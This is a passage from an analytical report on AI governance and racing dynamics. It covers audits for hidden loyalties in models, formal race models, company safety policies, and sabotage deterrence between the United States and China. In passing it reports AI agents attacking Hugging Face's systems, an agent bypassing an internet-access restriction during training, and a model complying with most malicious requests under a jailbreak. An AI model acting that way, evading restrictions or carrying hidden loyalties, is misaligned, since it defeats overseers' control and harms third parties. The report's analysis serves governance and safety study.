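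Mandatory reports would give the government much more information about what companies are doing, but would give Congress and the courts little about what the government is doing. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff. Hegseth is a member and Michael is one of three vice chairs, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, so two of the officials in the dispute with Anthropic will help write the rules for its whole industry. The Force's report is supposed to cover civil liberties, but the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan objected that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

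State governments are another check, because the president cannot dismiss their officials. In October OpenAI told California's governor that it supported requiring annual independent audits and effective shutdown controls. In November the state's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices, a suit OpenAI called unfair. An audit required by state law would be stronger than one promised in the Accord, because the state could sue a company that refused it.

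In June OpenAI proposed writing recent and pending state laws into a federal framework, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. National rules could cover companies that a single state cannot, but if they replaced state enforcement, a president who controlled the federal regulator would have fewer independent officials to worry about. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should settle such choices, and that only the federal government has the classified intelligence and expertise that some of them require. Federal or state audits of companies would not by themselves reveal how the Pentagon uses a model.

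Congress may become more active. Novak reported in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that Democrats had won at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats in the November elections. Novak expected investigations to begin in January. A hostile Congress can demand documents and withhold funding, powers that a voluntary accord does not provide.

So far, American institutions have shown more independence than China's. A judge ruled against the Pentagon, and voters gave control of Congress to the president's opponents. But most of the government's actions on AI in 2026 gave it more knowledge of companies or more power over them. Very few gave anyone more power over the government, the check that would matter most if a president tried to use AI to stay in office.

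### Which checks could hold against an unwilling government?

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to taking power. It still thinks safeguards would help, partly because some people would seize power only if the chance came without effort, and partly because no leader can be sure that a rival won't get the chance instead.

AI companies write model specs, documents that describe how a model should behave, and train their models to follow them. A spec could require a model to refuse unlawful orders from anyone, including the president and the company's own chief executive. The model would refuse as soon as it received the order, without waiting for a judge to rule. But in a constitutional crisis, the president, Congress and the courts may disagree about what the law is, and the company will have decided in advance whose interpretation the model should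 follow.

A company cannot enforce this check against a government that objects, because the government can buy from someone else. Since the September ruling, the government can also treat a supplier's refusals as a reason to exclude it. Congress could enforce the check by refusing to fund autonomous weapons that lack such limits, and courts could block purchases that broke the law. A president might ignore Congress and the courts, but once the weapons were in service, he would also have to get someone to retrain them.

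Forethought wants auditors who check for hidden loyalties to have access to the model's internal workings, its training data, the code that produced it and records of who changed what, because asking the model questions is far from enough. A simpler measure is to compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model and store it in several places, so that later checks can reveal tampering, though this cannot detect a loyalty that was already in the model when the fingerprint was taken.

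Current methods may not find a well-hidden loyalty even with full access. If they improve, a regulator or a state court could require a company to submit to an audit, but a federal agency could classify its own systems to keep auditors out. Congressional committees with security clearance would then be the most plausible enforcers. They would need their own technical staff, because an auditor chosen by the agency would depend on the agency for work.

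**Shared access** would give legislatures and courts AI as good as the president's, at least for strategy and legal analysis. A committee investigating the executive could then use AI to read millions of documents, or to find the weak point in a legal justification as quickly as the executive could produce one. Forethought favors sharing strategic abilities widely, including with all political parties, but restricting weapons research to closely supervised government bodies.

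Congress could pay for its own AI systems and pass a law guaranteeing access for itself and the courts. The president could veto such a law, and overriding the veto would take two thirds of both houses. If the government had taken over the only advanced project, Congress would have to ask the executive for the tools it needed to supervise the executive. If there were several private projects, Congress could buy those tools from a company the president did not control.

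Using several suppliers of military AI would make it harder for one company's hidden loyalty to spread through the armed forces. The Pentagon has suppliers other than Anthropic, and in September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). But having many suppliers gives less protection against the government itself. If every supplier had to accept the same terms, including obedience to any order the Pentagon considered lawful, their systems would all obey the same orders even if their hidden flaws differed. Congress could require the Pentagon to use a minimum number of suppliers and to let them set certain limits. Without such a law, the companies could resist only by all refusing the same terms, and each would be tempted to take the contract the others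 had turned down.

Protection for whistleblowers depends on judges and legislators who are willing to hear evidence that the government wants to keep secret. Employees could report a company to a regulator or a state attorney general, but they could face prosecution for reporting a classified federal project. They would need a lawful way to report it to Congress. They would also need courts to protect them from retaliation, because the press can publicise a case but cannot reinstate someone who has been fired.

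Automation would also weaken this protection more directly than the others, because a project run mostly by AI has few employees who could notice anything wrong. Forethought suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. Companies could test this now, while they still have enough human staff to investigate false alarms. For a government project, Congress would have to require the system and send the alerts to people the president could not dismiss.

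## Does racing make developers accept more risk?

Audits for hidden loyalties and tests of whether an AI system might escape its makers' control take time, so a developer that fears a rival will overtake it has a reason to cut them short. Researchers have modelled this incentive since at least 2013, and the conduct of AI companies in 2026 is a rough test of their models.

### A model of two teams

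*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

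A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by a gap *D*. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. Winning this way is worth at most *s* − *D* to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore prefers to overtake when

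*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader sets its safety at *D*/*e*, or at 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1. This is the highest level it can choose without tempting the follower to overtake it and losing the race.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.5 would lose to a follower that chose just under 0.3. The follower would accept a 70% chance of disaster because it sees no value in the leader's success. The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety level to 0.2, where the follower can't win even by dropping every precaution. The chance of disaster is then 80%. With a gap of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, *D*/*e* is 1, so the leader takes every precaution and there is no disaster.

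In this model, the gap is the leader's lead divided by the amount a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Nobody knows how much sooner dropping them would bring powerful AI. If it would save 30 months, a six-month lead would be a gap of 0.2. If it would save only six months, the same lead would be a gap of 1, and the leader could take every precaution without being overtaken.

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but in the derivation above only the follower's enmity limits how safe the leader can be. If the United States is ahead, the safety of its project therefore depends on how much China fears an American victory. Americans would then make their own project more dangerous by telling Chinese officials that their government might not survive an American victory.

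The model leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that something close to this is possible. During the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing was worse than risking nuclear war. The three fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI.

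### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for larger numbers of teams, for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know no team's capability, including their own. The table shows results from their formulas for teams with an enmity of 1 and random capabilities between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
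|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. If teams know nothing about anyone's capability, each of five expects to win only one time in five, so it has less reason to care whether its own system would be safe. If they know every team's capability, the danger comes from close races, which are more common with more teams. But adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners on safety. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

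In this example, the race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because a team that knows it is just behind can tell whether dropping a precaution would change the result.

These results conflict with part of the case for having several American projects. Forethought wanted companies of similar ability so that each could help check the others, but in this model similar ability makes competitors cut corners. A government could reduce the conflict by keeping several companies and holding them all to the same safety rules.

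In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that competition can also trap companies in a race they would be better off without. In their model, firms race when the market is above a critical size, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

### Luck and desperate followers

In Armstrong's model, the team with the best score always wins. Research also involves luck, so in the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), a better score improves a state's odds without guaranteeing victory. The model's decisiveness parameter sets how strong this effect is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 20.

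The risk of disaster generally rises with decisiveness, because when luck largely determines the winner, a state can improve its odds only slightly by giving up safety. Learning each other's capabilities leads states to compete less if they are far apart and to cut corners if they are close. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a state with a score advantage of 0.2 wins 77% of the time.

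They suggest that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, American officials could forecast how long the remaining work would take, and they greatly increased its funding. The officials later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which his colleagues had calculated was improbable. This example was chosen to fit the model, so it doesn't test it, but it suggests that an AI race could be most dangerous near the end.

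Similarly, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a small advantage matters little when the route to superintelligence is very uncertain, but as the uncertainty disappears, even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. Predictable returns from adding more chips would therefore make an AI race more dangerous, while doubts about whether current methods can reach superintelligence would make it less dangerous.

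A wide gap can also be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or if the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. But when hostility is high, a larger gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of this work. A frightened government that cannot catch up safely may decide that it has little to lose by taking the risk.

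This weakens the argument for a very large American lead. The United States could use the extra time to be careful, but if China expected to lose everything, it could deploy a system it did not know how to control.

### When slowing down is in a company's interest

In the models by Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses its level of safety once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what is known to be safe. In the simplest version, going beyond that limit brings a constant risk, *λ*, of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

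A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate *β*. By racing ahead of safety knowledge instead of keeping pace with it, a firm adds (1 − *g*)*α* to the growth of its profits. If both firms race, they cancel out part of each other's gains, and each adds only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). The outcome depends on how the risk compares with these two numbers:

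- If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and lasting restraint is impossible because each would do better by breaking it.
- If the risk is between the two numbers, racing and restraint can both last, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- If the risk is above (1 − *g*)*α*, perpetual racing cannot last, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

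For example, if *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If it advances at nine tenths of the maximum speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier, because companies give up less by waiting for it.

People who oppose slowing down often say that a rival would press ahead anyway. In this model, they are right if the risk is low, but at intermediate levels of risk their prediction can be self-fulfilling. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But companies and governments act on what they believe the risk to be, and two rivals that both wanted to avoid a disaster would still race towards one if they wrongly thought the risk was low.

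Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. If a firm can hide a new model for a long time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so cheating becomes more attractive. Armstrong's finding that knowing a rival's position can make an unrestrained race worse is compatible with this, because his teams have no agreement to protect. Any promise to slow down requires that knowledge.

### How much would a common rule help?

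Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing with restraint in a numerical example. It covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. With three companies racing, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule limited the share of computing power that every company spent on research, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

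Spending more on safety helps much less than slowing down. If every racing company put 25% of its computing power into safety, instead of the baseline 5%, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54%. If only one company adopted the slower pace, the risk would fall much less than under a common rule, because its rivals would slow down only part of the way.

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, and assumes that safety knowledge grows steadily with time. In this model, each year of normal safety work reduces the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. If people can learn to control very advanced AI only by working with it, extra years beforehand would help much less.

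Gan also sets the strength of competition at whatever level makes the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model cannot prove that competition causes the race, but it can show how strong the competition would have to be. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by about eleven times the amount that would make waiting worthwhile to companies that were only impatient and ignored the harm they did to others. The desire to beat rivals has to account for the rest of the gap.

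### Can a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of an American lead for safety work also assumes that developers with more time can make AI safer. Armstrong's model partly supports him, because a developer with a larger lead can take more precautions.

A country with a six-month lead could pause development for up to six months before a rival moving at a steady pace caught up. If AI systems did safety research ten times as fast as people, they could produce five years' worth of results in that time. Researchers would then be relying on work by the systems whose trustworthiness they were trying to establish, but they would still be better off than if they had no time.

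But a leader may not use its lead for safety. In Armstrong's model, a team gains nothing from winning by a wider margin, so it uses any lead it doesn't need for safety. A real company can use that lead to attract customers, and a government can use it to gain military power. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes Washington would consider a safety regime important, while the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend). Qian's interviews also suggest that a lead might not be used for safety, since nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

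Several competing companies hold the American lead over China. If the leading company is six months ahead of China but only one month ahead of another American company, it can pause development for one month before it loses first place. The United States could use the other five months of its lead only if the companies slowed down together, voluntarily or because the government made them.

Building a lead can also increase risk. A company that skips safety tests for a year to get further ahead has already taken the risk that the lead was supposed to reduce.

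### What the companies promised

Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy show how competition affects promises about safety. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the policy's third version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

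Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals continued. The new policy resembles Armstrong's formula, in which a leader can take only the precautions that its lead allows. Kaplan's claim goes further than Gan's model, in which one company's restraint lowers the risk, though by less than a common rule would.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

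These conditions make the clause stricter than it first seems. If a rival has already given everyone a dangerous ability, withholding it may protect few people. This reasoning applies to the misuse of a released model but not to a loss of control, because a second system that might escape its makers adds to the danger even if a rival has already built one.

Under both policies, a careless competitor can lead a more careful company to lower its standards, which then gives other companies a reason to lower theirs.

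### What they did

In 2026, however, two companies slowed some of their training. OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face in July. Rendall and colleagues cite the attack as evidence that AI systems knowingly violate rules meant to constrain them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack. It also delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

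OpenAI went further in September. After an agent bypassed a restriction on internet access during training, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits the company set for it.

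These decisions are evidence against the strong claim that no company in a race can risk stopping. Shelving a flagship model costs money and gives competitors an opening, but a two-week pause uses up only about a thirteenth of a six-month lead over China.

The pauses are weaker evidence about how companies would treat an existential risk. Each followed an incident or failed test that the company could see, and the company responsible could expect most of the blame. In the models, the disaster harms everyone equally and comes without warning. A company might respond well to visible failures and still accept a small chance of a catastrophe it had never observed.

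Amodei proposed three steps to address this problem in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Fudenberg and Koh note that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also voiced support, as did more than 1,300 computer scientists in an open letter. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies.

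Amodei's proposal that everyone slow down together is consistent with his company's decision in February, when Anthropic concluded that it should not have to stop alone. But the step that companies accepted in September only gives outsiders information and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Evaluators would see models before release, which could make a later agreement to slow down easier to check. Without such an agreement, learning that a rival was close behind could make a company hurry.

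Gan points out that the White House Accord, signed later that month, sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Gan predicts that it will not slow the race because each company would still gain as much by speeding up. The audits could still lower the risk if they led companies to take more care while developing AI at the same speed.

### American rivals and Chinese ones

Much of the pressure on American companies comes from other American companies. In December 2025, Altman declared a "Code Red" inside OpenAI after Google's Gemini surpassed ChatGPT on important tests, and he moved resources away from planned products to respond. Gan's model has three companies racing and no foreign government. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also models competing firms, and in its model, dividing the same resources among more firms is enough to shift effort from safety to speed.

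Armstrong's formula can be used to compare the two kinds of pressure. Suppose that the leading American company has an American rival with a gap of 0.05 and an enmity of 0.5, and a Chinese rival with a gap of 0.5 and an enmity of 1. Applied to each rival separately, the formula gives the following limits:

| Rivals the leader has to worry about | Highest safety it can afford | Chance of disaster |
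|---|---|---|
| The American and the Chinese company | 0.1 | 90% |
| Only the American company | 0.1 | 90% |
| Only the Chinese company | 0.5 | 50% |

In this invented case, removing China from the race would make no difference, because the closer American rival already forces the leader to cut almost all its precautions. A rule binding both American companies would reduce the chance of disaster from 90% to 50%. Competition with China would then become the main limit on safety.

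China also affects whether such a rule is possible. Opponents of regulation invoke the fear of China, which can keep American companies racing each other even when those companies are not thinking about China. The fear is more reasonable for a long American slowdown than for a short one. If a rule delayed American companies by three months and Chinese laboratories kept up their pace, the American companies would still be about three months ahead. Their lead could be larger, because Chinese laboratories learn so much from American models that the delay could slow them too.

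The evidence from 2026 fits this division. OpenAI was worried enough by Google's progress to change its plans, and Anthropic made its willingness to pause depend on its lead over competitors in general. Neither case shows that companies would ignore a Chinese rival only weeks behind. For now, though, competition between American companies seems to put more daily pressure on safety than competition with China does.

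### Safety practice at Chinese developers

If Chinese developers take fewer precautions, it matters more that they do not reach superintelligence first. Armstrong's model gives a reason to expect any company that is behind to take fewer precautions. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the follower in that model sets its safety level to the leader's multiplied by 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If the leader's safety is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, the follower's safety is 0.2.

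The available comparisons fit this expectation fairly well. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded the safety practices of eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Of the Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba a D−, but the American companies Meta and xAI also received a D. Being behind seems to have mattered at least as much as being Chinese, although eight companies are too few to separate the two effects.

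A US government test found a larger difference. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The centre is part of a government competing with China, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The test measured protection against misuse by customers, not against a loss of control.

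At least one Chinese developer has acknowledged the larger risks. In May 2024 Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and to stop if they could not stay below it. Like Anthropic's promise, these commitments are not binding.

Publishing weights creates a separate problem. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was still on its own computers. If a Chinese company found a similar fault after publishing a model's weights, it could fix the next version but could not recall the copies that people had downloaded. American companies that publish weights have the same problem, but the practice is more common in China.

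Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race between a democracy and an autocracy. They assume that the autocracy minds disasters less, partly because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, this makes the democracy less careful too, because it responds to its rival's weaker precautions by cutting its own. The assumption may be wrong about China, whose government has strong reasons to fear any system it cannot control. But if American developers believed that China minded disasters less, they might cut their precautions anyway.

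Chinese laboratories take weaker precautions, but this is less dangerous while they remain several months behind than it would be if they were ahead. A system that matches an American model from six months earlier will often have faults that people have already seen, though it may also have new ones. This is an advantage of an American lead, but it shrinks if American companies drop their own precautions to stay ahead.

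## Could one side's approach to superintelligence start a war?

A government that is losing the AI race can speed up, drop its precautions, or attack the country in the lead. In a preventive war, a state fights now because it expects to be at a rival's mercy later. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have traced wars to shifts of power between states, and few shifts would be as large as one side reaching superintelligence.

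### Why a state might attack first

The leading country could try to reassure its rival by promising to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it had a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by such a promise from the United States. Some American writing on AI makes the promise harder to believe. Katzke and Futerman point to Amodei's hope, in his 2024 essay, that military superiority would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

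Suppose the threatened government considers domination by its rival as bad as a ruinous war. Attacking looks better to it than waiting if the chance that the rival will otherwise gain control, multiplied by the chance that an attack would prevent this, exceeds the chance that the attack would start such a war.

| Chance that the rival gains control if left alone | Chance that an attack would stop it | Highest risk of ruinous war the attacker would accept |
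|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 10% | 8% |

The figures are invented, but they show how strongly a government's beliefs affect the risk of war it would accept. If it raised its estimate of the danger from 2% to 80%, it would accept forty times the risk of a ruinous war.

In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out Moscow about helping, but it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb the next year. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both do, and either could use them to retaliate for an attack on its data centres.

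Katzke and Futerman reply that the attacker would have options between submission and all-out nuclear war. It could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope to keep the war limited. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, though its recent nuclear build-up has made some analysts doubt the promise. Non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because the attacker would expect milder retaliation. The attacker would also have to act before the rival finished its system, because a system that gave a decisive advantage would leave the attacker unable to deter the rival.

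### Espionage or attack

The threatened state could steal the leader's work instead of destroying it. Katzke and Futerman argue that this puts an American superintelligence project in a dilemma. If espionage succeeds, China keeps pace and the United States loses the lead it sought. If American security stops the spying, China has more reason to attack. Strict security would probably also mean moving the work to a few guarded sites, where a single strike could do more damage.

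They think the United States could pursue superintelligence without a significant risk of war only under one of three conditions:

- Its nuclear-armed rivals have not grasped what superintelligence could do.
- It can mislead them about how close it is.
- China thinks its own chances of winning the race are good enough that it would rather not risk an attack.

Katzke and Futerman reject the first condition because a United States whose rivals were unaware of superintelligence would have no reason to race. That follows in their model, where governments are well informed, but in practice Washington could race because it wrongly believed Beijing was racing too. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will watch American projects closely, but notes that doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people there than in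 the United States. Those people might not recognise the danger until late. The first condition could therefore hold for years and then fail suddenly.

The second would require extraordinary secrecy, since a rival can monitor electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. The third would require a race so close that the United States had no time for safety. A long American lead would provide that time, but it would also leave China with little hope of winning, which is when Katzke and Futerman think an attack becomes tempting.

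### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using this temptation as a deterrent. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. Under their plan, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), each state threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. The sabotage could begin covertly and escalate to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centres as a last resort. If the threats worked, both sides would slow down, because neither could expect the other to let its bid succeed.

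The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The plan needs a red line, a step that both sides know would provoke sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. The leading side could advance in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without people. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a devastating cyberattack on vital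 infrastructure, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be.

Their red line is clear in principle but hard to observe, because from outside, a data centre full of AIs doing research looks much like one full of chatbots serving customers. Sabotage might also come too late. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis considers what such a regime would have to achieve. Hendrycks and Khoja report his worry that autonomous research could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, and answer that most projections say months to years. If spies needed two months to notice and their government needed another month to decide, sabotage would come in time to stop a year-long process but far too late to stop a six-week one.

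A saboteur also has to find the project. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that developers could put data centres underground or spread the work over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's largest data centres are hard to bury because they give off so much heat, and that hiding or hardening them would take time and money away from research. This seems right for now, but a government that expected sabotage would have strong reason to accept the delay and expense.

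Even a successful attack might achieve little, since the owner can rebuild a data centre or move training elsewhere. The Stuxnet computer worm ruined about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. But a delay might be enough for a close follower. By most estimates, an attack that delayed the leading American project by seven months would erase its current lead over China. Erasing America's lead in computing power through sabotage would be much harder. If China has a sixteenth of America's computing power, it would have to destroy about 94% of the American total to make the two equal.

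Hendrycks and Khoja also answer an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), who argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state, because it would lose the same thing by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, and so might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that milder sabotage would still push the state towards less risky methods and force it to spend on defence, and that pressing on would reveal its intentions to everyone. These effects might slow a determined government rather than stop it.

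The most serious problem is escalation. Wildeford and Delaney interpret the 2018 US nuclear posture review to mean that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk a nuclear response by sabotaging American data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja use the generals' warning to show that vague threats work, but it also weakens their argument, because it would help deter China from such sabotage.

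The attack might also be hard to trace, which would make war much harder to avoid. Hendrycks and Khoja say traceability does not matter, because a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. But if agents acting without orders, like those that attacked Hugging Face, had broken into a Chinese laboratory during a crisis, Beijing could easily have mistaken the break-in for the first stage of an American campaign. The incident channel that the United States announced after the September summit with China could help prevent such a mistake.

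Better defences around AI projects could raise the risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that if the projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Deterrence would then depend on a threat that each side would be terrified to carry out and might not believe when the other side made it.

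Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. States would be tempted to sabotage one another even without a doctrine, they say, and agreed rules might at least prevent misunderstandings. They are right about the temptation, but announcing the threat of sabotage also gives the leading state a reason to hide and fortify its projects, which would make the rules harder to apply. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hides and fortifies its projects and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

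Other proposals try to reduce the motive for attacking. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning, partly by preparing to counter new military uses of AI. A government confident that its nuclear deterrent would survive a rival's superintelligence would have much less reason to strike first, so Fearon's suggestions for protecting submarines and hiding weapons would help prevent war as well as conquest, provided both sides adopted them.

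### How likely is an attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examined three scenarios for preventive war and concluded that its probability is low in absolute terms. Drawing on this paper, Rendall and colleagues say it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a similar gamble would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

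Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that was behind would have to go to war based on a forecast, while a leader that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose and could use the technology in the attack. If the United States built AGI first, it would therefore be the likelier attacker, trying to stop China from catching up, whereas most of the debate about sabotage assumes that China would be.

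Leaders' beliefs matter at least as much as the technology. The RAND study found the odds of attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first, as quoted in Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders who understand what powerful AI could do might become more willing to attack, but keeping them ignorant means hoping that powerful AI will bring stability when it arrives. Understanding could also make leaders more willing to negotiate, because they are unlikely to agree to limit a danger they do not believe in.

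Strategy games give some idea of what people do once they accept the premise. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which teams act as governments and AI companies. Katzke and Futerman report that teams that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest why: without a treaty guaranteeing other countries' independence, any state not allied with the winner could see the winner's use of "radically transformative AI" as a threat to its own existence.

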